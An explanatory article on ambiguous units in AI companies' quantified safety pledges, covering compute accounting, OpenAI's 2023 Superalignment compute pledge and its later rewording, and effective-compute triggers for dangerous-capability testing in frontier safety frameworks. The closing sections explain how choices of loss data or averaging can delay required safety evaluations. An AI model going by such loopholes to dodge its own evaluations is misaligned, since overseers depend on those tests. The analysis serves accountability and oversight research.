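# Ambiguous units of measure in quantified AI safety pledges

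## What a number in a safety pledge has to specify

A quantified safety pledge is a public promise by an AI company that attaches a number to its safety work, meaning the research, testing and precautions intended to keep AI systems from doing harm. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give part of that work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Companies have also published figures for hours of red-teaming (trying to make a system fail or do harm to find its weak points), numbers of evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and money for outsiders who report flaws. Some of these figures describe work already done. Outsiders treat all such figures as evidence of how seriously a company takes a risk, and compare them across years and companies.

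The comparison works only if the number has a settled unit, which it often lacks. "An evaluation" may be a single question or a suite of thousands. A share of computing power may be measured against any of several totals. A company can then meet its promise by doing far less than readers expected, and nobody can show from the published text that it fell short.

### The parts of a quantity

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a vocabulary for this problem. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) shares with other standards bodies, defines a quantity as a property whose size can be expressed as "a number and a reference". The reference is usually a unit, though it can also be a measurement procedure. A unit is an agreed quantity of the same kind as what is being measured; the metre, for example, is an agreed length.

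Percentages and counts are awkward here because their unit is the number one. In a mass fraction, for example, grams are divided by grams and cancel. Such quantities still "convey more information than a number", as OIML puts it, and they can differ in kind, as a count of objects and a mass fraction do. This causes most of the ambiguity in safety pledges. Ten percent of a company's staff and ten percent of its chips have the same unit, but neither can be converted into the other, so the words around the number have to specify which is meant.

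NIST, the US standards institute, has two rules for writers about units: a unit symbol should never be the only source of information about a quantity, and the unit should not include details of what was measured. A "safety chip-hour" breaks the second rule. A chip-hour is one hour of work by one chip, and whether that hour went to safety is a separate claim that needs its own definition.

A company that puts a number in a safety pledge has to specify many things about that number, and the phrase "ten percent for safety" on its own specifies almost none of them.

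| Part of the quantity | What "ten percent for safety" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Thing measured | Computing power, staff, working time or money |
| Unit | Chips, chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars; with several chip models, also the ratio for converting one into another |
| Numerator (what counts as safety work) | Safety research alone, or also tests before release, filters on customers' use and computer security |
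| Denominator (the total) | Everything the company runs, its research only, or what it held on some past date |
| Boundary (the rule for what is in and out) | Rented machines, partners' data centers, contractors, and work that serves two purposes |
| Period | A day, a year, an average over several years, or no period at all |
| Basis | What the company promised, allocated, had available, used or paid for |
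| Measurer | The safety team, the finance department, an outside auditor or nobody |

Some of these details are hard to settle in practice, including which computing capacity counts as a developer's. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much capacity the leading developers use, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes this difficulty. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in their own data centers and sell access to them. The developer may earn money from that capacity but have no power to move it to research. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding it changes these developers' totals by around 10 to 25 percent. Either choice is honest, but it also changes any share that uses such a total as its denominator.

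A pledge that refers to training compute also has to specify which operations count. People commonly count only those needed to train the final version of the system, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends also counting all the compute the project used upstream of the final system.

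Metrologists call this kind of doubt definitional uncertainty. NPL India, the country's national measurement institute, defines it as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the thing measured. Only a fuller definition reduces it, however good the instruments. OpenAI, for instance, put its capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts without specifying whether this meant the power draw of the computing equipment or of whole facilities, cooling included. One more word in the disclosure would have settled this, but Epoch AI had to guess, and it put a 90 percent probability on the equipment reading. If the figure instead covers whole facilities, the equipment's power is lower than 1.9 gigawatts by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

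### Promises, reports and triggers

When a company pledges a future percentage, the total behind it does not exist yet, so the company has to say in advance which total it means and when it will measure it. A report on the past covers finished events, so records can in principle confirm it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes such a report, a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. The company also said it planned to bring in outside evaluators to monitor figures of this kind.

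A trigger ties an action to a threshold. For example, a company may promise to retest its models whenever their "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) has grown by a set multiple. This number doesn't commit the company to any particular amount of effort. If its unit is ambiguous, the company can delay acting by choosing a reading under which it has not yet reached the threshold.

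A percentage for one period may be poor evidence of the percentage for a longer one. A report of ten percent for one quarter does not show that a four-year promise of ten percent is on course, since the other fifteen quarters may differ.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount measured on a given date, such as the number of chips a company has running on December 31, while a flow is an amount added up over a period, such as the chip-hours the company used during the year.

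A pledge of a share of a company's computing capacity has to specify the date on which that capacity is measured, because capacity in AI grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to about 384,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. A share of "OpenAI's capacity in 2025" could refer to either figure or to anything between them, and the larger is about four and a half times the smaller.

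Comparisons between companies also depend on the unit. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, about 42 percent of OpenAI's bill. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the difference, including cheaper chips and differences in accounting. Another is that year-end capacity is a stock and annual spending is a flow. If Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, the year-end count includes all of it, but the annual bill includes very little of its cost.

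A pledge that refers to a stock of chips has to specify whether it counts chips sold or chips running. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if a chip takes one quarter to install, or about 12 million if it takes two.

### Units of compute

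The smallest unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Many people write "FLOPs" for both, a habit that the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* argues against. A comment on the post quotes someone who had read that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 "flops", and concluded that the model had needed ten million times more than the brain. But the brain figure is a speed and the GPT-3 figure is a total, so dividing the total by the speed gives ten million seconds. This means the training took as many operations as a brain performs in around 100 days.

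The number of FLOP/s a company has installed on a given date is a stock, even though FLOP/s measures speed. The operations the company runs on that hardware over a year are a flow.

Companies' own logs tend to count chip-hours, or GPU-hours, after the graphics processors that do most AI work. Converting hours into operations takes two more numbers:

operations = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

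Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (a compact format that trades precision for speed). An hour at that peak is 7.12 × 10^18 operations. At 40 percent utilization, an hour is 2.85 × 10^18. A chip that a safety team reserves but leaves idle performs no operations, but its hours still count toward a pledge measured in allocated chip-hours.

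The peak is a convention too. *peak FLOPS* calculates the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers as 989 trillion operations per second, based on 528 arithmetic units each doing 1,024 operations per clock tick at 1.83 billion ticks per second. Nvidia doubles this figure for data in which two of every four values are zero, because the chip can skip the zeros, although it does no more arithmetic than before. The doubled figure is 1,979 trillion, which is also the chip's 8-bit speed without the doubling. An engineer therefore can't tell from the number 1,979 alone which of the two speeds somebody has quoted.

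Most large developers run several kinds of chip, so adding up their capacity requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 and an Amazon Trainium2 as 0.66. An H100-equivalent hour is one hour of one H100-equivalent's capacity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, uses the same name for a slightly different measure, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits before taking the ratio. Epoch AI notes that such variants mostly agree, since a chip's peak speed tends to double when the number of bits is halved. It also calls its measure an imperfect proxy, because actual performance can differ from published specifications.

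Memory speed is one reason a chip can have more than one H100 equivalent. *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists the same peak arithmetic speed for Nvidia's H200 and H100, but the H200 moves data faster, at 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. One H200 therefore counts as 1.0 H100s by arithmetic and 1.43 by memory speed. Both ratios are defensible, because arithmetic often limits training, while memory often limits the work of answering users.

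Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s and 100,000 H200s, and uses 20,000 of the H200s for safety work. Measured by arithmetic speed, the fleet is equal to 200,000 H100s, and safety work gets 10 percent of it. Measured by memory speed, the fleet is equal to about 243,000 H100s, and the same 20,000 chips make up 11.8 percent of it.

The effect on real totals can be much larger. Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while compute measured in peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

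Last, a pledge has to specify which uses of the chips it counts. The chips may be training a model, running experiments, serving customers (engineers call running a finished model inference) or standing idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish their compute use under roughly these headings. Some uses fit more than one heading. When a company runs models internally to write code, carry out evaluations or produce material for further training, it is using inference to do research. Whether a pledge counts this as research affects the denominator. The same number of chip-hours spent on safety is a larger share of research compute than of all the company's compute.

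### Inflation, silent redefinition and open revision

Inflation means choosing, from the readings a unit allows, one that makes the same effort look larger. The company with two kinds of chip would be inflating its figure if it picked the memory ratio to announce 11.8 percent, even though the arithmetic and every word of the announcement would be correct.

Dean and Larsen warn that work on making AI more capable can be misclassified "without explicit deception". It need not take much planning either. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies adjust or reframe their activities to stay out of a restricted category. Under a safety pledge, companies are tempted to do the opposite and reframe work so that it counts as safety work.

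Silent redefinition means changing what a published number means without saying so or recalculating earlier figures. If the same company reports 10 percent measured by arithmetic one year and 11.8 percent measured by memory speed the next, under the same heading, readers will see growth that didn't happen. Recalculating the earlier year by memory speed, which accountants call restatement, would give 11.8 percent for both years. A company can also silently redefine a promise, by making it about all its computing power and later judging itself against research computing alone.

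A company breaks a pledge when it has fully specified what it would do and then does less. Companies may favor vague pledges partly because they are hard to break.

Changing a definition openly, with a date and a reason, is not deceptive. Epoch AI did this with its measure of chips in November 2026. Li (2026) announced the change in the title, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, and the later growth figures included the old measure alongside the new. An open revision can still weaken a promise, but critics can see what changed and object to it.

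Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company inflated its figure or honestly chose between two reasonable readings, because the difference lies in the motive. A more practical test is whether a reader could work out the other figure from what the company published. Silent redefinition is even harder to prove, because one has to show what the number originally meant. If a company only ever said "ten percent for safety", there is no original meaning to hold it to. Auditors avoid this problem by asking for written criteria before they check a figure.

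## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute, 2023 to 2026

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, to work on how people could keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised a large amount of computing power for this problem, which it wanted to solve within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend). Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. People have argued ever since about whether the company kept its promise, and much of the argument is about what it promised.

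### The wording of July 2023

The pledge appears twice in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", without attaching a period to the compute. Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

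The two passages also differ on who or what would receive the compute. In the opening, "this effort" comes at the end of a sentence about starting a team to solve the problem, so it could mean the team's work or the whole attempt. The later passage refers only to the problem. OpenAI went on to call the team its "chief basic research bet", but added that it expected "many teams to contribute". It never stated that the compute belonged to Superalignment alone, but anyone who read only the opening had good reason to think so, because the new team and the 20 percent appear in the same sentence.

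"Dedicating" does not specify whether the 20 percent refers to chips that OpenAI reserves, budgets or runs. The pledge also gives no unit for "compute."

"Secured" is harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI rents virtually all of its computing power from cloud companies, so the word can't simply mean "owned". It might cover only the machines running for OpenAI in July 2023, or it might also cover capacity that a cloud company had agreed by then to deliver in 2024 or later, which could have been a much larger amount. OpenAI published neither figure.

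The words "to date" fix the total as of the day of the announcement, so compute that OpenAI obtained afterwards doesn't count. This is the clearest part of the pledge, but also the part people most often dropped when they repeated it. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* kept it, referring to "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like four years of future capacity. Leike, who wrote the announcement with one other person, shortened it further when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

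In OpenAI's pledge, "over the next four years" can modify either "dedicating" or "secured". If it modifies "dedicating", OpenAI would provide a fixed amount of computing power over four years. If it modifies "secured", the 20 percent applies to all the computing power OpenAI had already arranged to have during those years. Some readers in 2023 understood it the second way and expected OpenAI to dedicate a fifth of nearly all the computing power it would have until 2027.

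Even if "over the next four years" modifies "dedicating", which is the more natural reading, the amount is unclear. Compute can be measured in chips, which are a stock, or in the chip-hours that research uses over time, which are a flow. OpenAI did not specify whether it meant a fifth of its 2023 chips for all four years or a fifth of one year's chip-hours spread over four years. The first would provide four times as much compute as the second.

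### What the readings add up to

The gap between the readings depends on how fast the company grows. A hypothetical company runs 100 units of computing capacity in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, for a total of 4,000 unit-years (a unit-year is one unit running for one year). When it made its pledge, it had already signed a contract that would bring its capacity to 300 units from the second year on. The table shows how many units safety work receives each year, with their share of that year's capacity in brackets.

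| Reading of "20 percent" | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | Unit-years | Share of all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company runs | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of what it had running or under contract at the start | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 60 (6.7%) | 60 (2.2%) | 200 | 5% |
| A fifth of the first-year fleet, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 | 2% |
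| 5 percent of the first-year fleet, every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same 20 unit-years, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 | 0.5% |

The largest total under the five readings is 40 times the smallest. But three of the readings give the same 20 percent in the first year, so anyone who checked after twelve months could not have told which of the three OpenAI was following.

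A fixed amount of compute also takes up a smaller share of the company's capacity the longer the company waits to deliver it. Eighty unit-years would take up four-fifths of the company's capacity in the first year but only 3 percent in the fourth.

OpenAI's capacity has grown at about this pace. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), put it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, slightly more than a tripling each year. Friar didn't specify a date within each year, and Epoch AI treats the figures as year-end totals. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which was 6.7 percent of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025. These percentages are almost identical to those in the third row.

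Growth was probably faster when measured in chips, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's main estimate, based on the gigawatt figures, is that OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud bills, starts from a higher figure for the end of 2024 and gives 3.2-fold growth. Tripling is therefore a fair assumption and may be a little low.

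If "secured" meant running, these figures also allow a rough estimate of what OpenAI had promised. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 draws 1,453 watts, including its share of the servers and other equipment. If OpenAI's entire 0.2 gigawatts had powered H100s, it would have had about 138,000 of them at the end of 2023. The true figure in H100-equivalents was lower if part of the fleet was older, and it was lower still in July. A fifth of 138,000 is about 27,500, which is a generous upper limit on the number of H100-equivalents pledged. That is 1.6 percent of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

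The difference in money is also large. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A fifth of all that computing would have cost $4.6 billion over the two years.

### What the team received

Four days after Leike announced his resignation, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which reported that the Superalignment team had never received the promised compute. A half-dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than 20 percent. Researchers could request extra capacity between budgets, which the company called "flex" compute, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among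 those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

One source said there had never been a clear method for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether to expect "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or one or two percent a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. The ambiguity affected outsiders, who had only the announcement to go on, but it also kept the team from planning for the compute it was supposed to use, even though its members worked under someone who had helped write the pledge.

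All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team, which OpenAI later dissolved, never had anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. This comparison uses the fixed total, which is more favorable to the company, so OpenAI's later growth can't explain the shortfall. Even if the sources are right, the company may still have been on course to deliver a smaller total, or to deliver most of it late.

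The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back. Sutskever, who had been the team's most influential advocate, did not return to work. One source said that the team had lacked compute from the start, which would mean that Sutskever's loss of influence did not cause the shortage.

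These people all spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs and others their shares in the company. Several may have had a grievance, and nobody published a budget or a usage log. But Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and the account of the rejected requests was specific enough for OpenAI to deny if it was false.

### The reply to the senators

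Two months after Kahn's article, five U.S. senators (2024) wrote to Altman with twelve questions. The first was whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The senators cited both the announcement and Kahn's article in footnotes, but their wording left out "secured to date" and the four-year period, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honor the pledge, so the company could answer yes without giving a figure.

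Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied for the company, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns*. OpenAI wrote that it had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured to AI safety", to be allocated "over a multi-year period". It said that it still upheld the commitment and had "always intended" it to cover safety work throughout the company rather than a single team's. On August 1, 2024, Altman posted a shorter version, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its* (2024) reproduced.

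| Version | 20 percent of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| Question from the U.S. Senate, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | None given |
| OpenAI's reply to the senators | Resources "we had secured" (at least 20 percent) | AI safety across the company | "A multi-year period" |
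| Altman's post in Engadget, August 2024 | "The computing resources" (at least 20 percent) | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

OpenAI's reply slightly strengthened the promise by adding "at least". It kept the original total, since "had secured" refers to July 2023, but did not point out that the senators had asked about a different and far larger one. A reader who didn't already know the difference would hardly notice it from the verb tense. Altman's post omits "had secured" and, read literally, promises a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. He introduced it with "as we said last july", although OpenAI had not promised that in July 2023.

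In 2023 OpenAI described the Superalignment team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. If the change of purpose means that all of the existing work counts toward the 20 percent, the company can meet its pledge without doing anything new.

Suppose the invented company had always used 3 percent of its compute for ordinary safety work on its products and continued to do so. That comes to 3, 9, 27 and 81 units over the four years, or 120 unit-years. A promise of a fifth of the first-year fleet in every year requires only 80 unit-years. The company would exceed its promise by half without running any experiments on superintelligence, because its safety work grows with the company while the promised total stays fixed.

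One critic of OpenAI at first called the reply an attempt to make people doubt their own memory, since everyone had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. He later corrected himself, because the announcement promised compute for the problem, not the team. He maintained that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team compute without even a plan for when it would get some, but conceded that, taken literally, the pledge might not oblige OpenAI to provide any compute before 2027. He was right to make both concessions. He was also right to complain that OpenAI knew people were mistaking the pledge for a share of all its compute and had many chances to correct them.

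### One or two percent, on the oldest chips

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker published a more precise figure in an investigation of Altman, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the same day. *OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer TheZvi, quotes the passage on the pledge. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually received between one and two percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

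The team existed for about ten and a half months. If OpenAI's capacity was already tripling every year, it grew 2.6-fold in that time, and a fifth of the July 2023 fleet, running throughout, would have made up about 12 percent of all the compute OpenAI had over the period. A twentieth would have made up about 3 percent. The reported one or two percent is lower than either of these readings of the pledge would give. It fits the pledge only if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute later, or was giving a good deal of it to other teams.

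The complaint about old chips raises the question of what unit the percentage was measured in. Farrow and Marantz's sources spoke of a share of "compute", and different people may have been counting different things. Suppose a company has 60,000 old chips and 40,000 new ones, and gives 20,000 of the old ones to its safety team. Each new chip does three times as much arithmetic as an old one, which is roughly the ratio between Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Each new chip uses 1,275 watts and each old one 812.5, the figures Epoch AI uses for the H100 and A100 in their servers.

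| What the company counts | Safety team | Whole company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20% |
| Electrical power | 16.3 megawatts | 99.8 megawatts | 16% |
| Arithmetic, in new-chip equivalents | 6,667 | 60,000 | 11% |

The company could correctly announce 20 percent even though the team can do only 11 percent of the arithmetic. Even the lowest figure may overstate the team's capacity, because some experiments need more memory or faster links between chips than an old cluster has, however many chips it contains.

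OpenAI distinguishes between types of hardware when it plans its own work. Friar wrote in January 2026 that the company trains its leading models "on premium hardware when capability matters most" and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines. Friar described much the same policy that August in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). These statements are not firm evidence about 2023, but they show that a percentage of OpenAI's compute is hard to interpret without knowing which machines it includes.

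OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which was bound to become its oldest. Critics who hold the company to the words "secured to date" can't also demand its newest chips in 2026. At most, the wording supports a claim to a representative share of the 2023 hardware. If the researcher's account is right, the team did not get that either, because it was given the worst cluster of 2023 and early 2024, which was not typical of what OpenAI had.

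Critics' figures can also change when others repeat them. Tech Brew's summary of the investigation said the team's one or two percent was "on the oldest hardware", whereas the researcher had said that most of it was. The summary also described the pledge as a promise to give the team a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

### How much of this OpenAI can defend

OpenAI has a better case than this history may suggest. It pledged the compute to a problem that it said many teams would work on, not to a single team. It tied the amount to a past date and gave itself four years to spend it, with no schedule. It also had a reason to spend late, because it planned first to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then to "use vast amounts of compute to scale our efforts". Under that plan, most of the computing would come after the first success, so a low share in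 the first year does little to show that OpenAI broke its pledge.

A small team also probably couldn't have used much more compute right away. Superalignment had about 25 members when it ended, and a fifth of the 2023 fleet might have given each of them as many as 1,100 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, so a fifth of all compute, if taken from that half, would have used up 40 percent of it. A company racing its competitors was unlikely to promise that much, and the wording of OpenAI's pledge doesn't include such a promise.

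Yet Kahn's sources say the team asked for more compute and executives refused, which suggests the team did not have all it could use. Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her reported answer makes sense only if both of them understood the pledge to be much larger than its wording strictly required. The smallest reading, half a percent of the company's compute over four years, would have been realistic.

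The announcement was partly a job advertisement, and Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". People who joined or stayed because of it had to guess its size, and the vague wording encouraged them to guess high. The New Yorker article values the pledged compute at potentially more than a billion dollars, which is plausible for a fifth of the 2023 fleet over four years but far too low for a fifth of all OpenAI's compute over that period.

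The original wording clearly allowed one of the changes OpenAI made in 2024, the statement that the compute was not for a single team. Three others altered the pledge. The first widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to "AI safety". OpenAI could argue that the two overlap, since in 2023 it had already included scaling up new methods "to deployment", but that covers only part of the difference. The phrase "a multi-year period" removed the deadline, and "the computing resources", in Altman's post, changed the total against which the 20 percent is measured. OpenAI did not announce any of these as a change. It presented the reply and the post as restatements of what it had said in July 2023, which makes them cases of silent redefinition, whatever the motive.

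Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI "always intended" the pledge to cover the whole company. A planning document from 2023 would help, but none is public. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's claim to be upholding the pledge, though it could easily be true on a generous reading. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily between Epoch AI's estimates, it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalent years of computing in 2024 and 2025 together. The smallest reading of the pledge requires at most 27,500 H100-equivalent years, so OpenAI could have fulfilled it by the end of 2025 by using an average of 2.4 percent of its computing for safety work of every kind. If the pledge means a fifth of the 2023 fleet for all four years, the average would have had to be nearly 10 percent.

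The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet its pledge even if it had done nothing so far. At its size at the end of 2025, the company's whole fleet could supply the smallest amount in about six days, and the equivalent of a fifth of the 2023 fleet running for four years in about 23 days. Nobody can therefore show yet that OpenAI has broken its pledge. But if Kahn's and The New Yorker's sources are telling the truth, the evidence indicates that the company gave its main team for this problem far less compute than the team's leaders had reason to expect, and then dissolved the team.

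OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the pledged compute it has used. Neither of Friar's two essays on the company's computing power mentions the pledge. The 20 percent in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) is a different quantity. OpenAI's Superalignment grants to outside researchers were a separate promise in dollars.

OpenAI could give such an account in the annual report on its mission. It agreed to publish this report when it restructured in October 2025, in return for the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The first report had not been published by September 2026, when the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) listed eight topics it should cover. The campaign wanted specific numbers for the resources that OpenAI gives its safety committee, so that people could track them over time, but it did not ask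 about the 20 percent.

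## Promises to test at every multiple of effective compute, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's 2023 pledge used computing power to measure effort. AI companies have also used computing power to schedule tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These schedules appear in safety frameworks, which set out what a company will test for and what it will do if a model is dangerous. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), sixteen companies had agreed by August 2024 to evaluate their models for severe risks. Three of them had already published detailed frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

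All three developers planned to repeat their tests whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple. Developers can't test all the time, and a model may gain a dangerous ability between rounds. Models tend to improve as developers use more computing to train them, so growth in compute is a rough guide to how much may have changed since the last round. "Effective" compute is meant to also include better training methods, which improve models without extra chips.

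### How the multiple works

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain

Effective compute is physical training compute (the number of operations the chips perform) multiplied by the efficiency gain (how many times more compute the old methods would have needed for the same result). Suppose a lab has promised to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it trains a model with twice as many operations as the last one it tested. If the lab estimates that its methods have become twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold and the lab must test the model. If it estimates a gain of 1.5 for the same model, effective compute has grown threefold and the promise doesn't require a test.

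To estimate the gain, a lab can train a series of smaller models with its old methods and record each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, so the lab can fit a curve to these results and extend it to larger models. It then measures the new model's loss and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined effective compute along these lines and gave loss on a test set as an example of what the company would track.

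A small error in the loss produces a large error in the compute estimated from it. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a fourfold increase in compute lowers loss by 6.7 percent and a threefold increase lowers it by 5.3 percent. Whether the lab has to test then depends on a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

The effective compute multiple also depends on which test data the lab uses and how it averages the results. Suppose a new model's gains match a sixfold increase in compute on coding but only a twofold increase on science. The lab must test if it uses the ordinary average, which is 4, but not if it uses the geometric mean, which is about 3.5 and at least as natural for multiples.

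To reproduce the figure, an outsider would need the number of training operations, the curve for the old methods, the test data and the weight given to each part of that data. Companies keep most of this secret. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a model's architecture, cost and size among the details that even external reviewers may not disclose.

### The three early promises

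| Framework | Multiple of effective compute | Time limit | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold, including during training | Every three months | "will conduct" |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold, during training runs | None in the same sentence | "will evaluate" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Every three months "of fine-tuning progress" | "aiming to evaluate" |

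TheZvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's promise to test "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", and the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* gives the same interval. This interval is short enough that a single discovery could span it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) mentions "a 2x compute efficiency improvement" as something a fully autonomous AI researcher might discover, and that improvement would double effective compute without any new chips.

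The sixfold figure comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which states it as an aim, so the company could miss it without breaking a promise.

The time limits cover improvements that take little training compute, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and giving a model better tools. "Three months of fine-tuning progress" could mean either three calendar months or the amount of progress the company usually makes in three months.

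Suppose a training run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and ends at eight times the effective compute of the last tested model. Under the twofold rule, the company tests on days 25, 50 and 100. Under the fourfold rule it tests only on day 50, and under the sixfold rule only on day 75. Neither the fourfold nor the sixfold rule requires a test of the finished model, because it has only 2 times the effective compute of the day 50 version and about 1.3 times that of the day 75 version.

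Anthropic allowed for the gaps between tests with a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model just short of triggering a warning would be tested again after its effective compute had grown fourfold, which left a factor of 1.5 before the expected danger. This margin was meant to let training continue while staff ran the tests. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer", which the forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* gives as at least sixfold. A sixfold buffer with a sixfold testing interval leaves no margin, because in the worst case the next test comes just as the model becomes dangerous.

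Both buffers depend on the efficiency estimate. If Anthropic underestimated growth by a factor of 1.5, an apparent fourfold increase would really be sixfold and use up the whole buffer.

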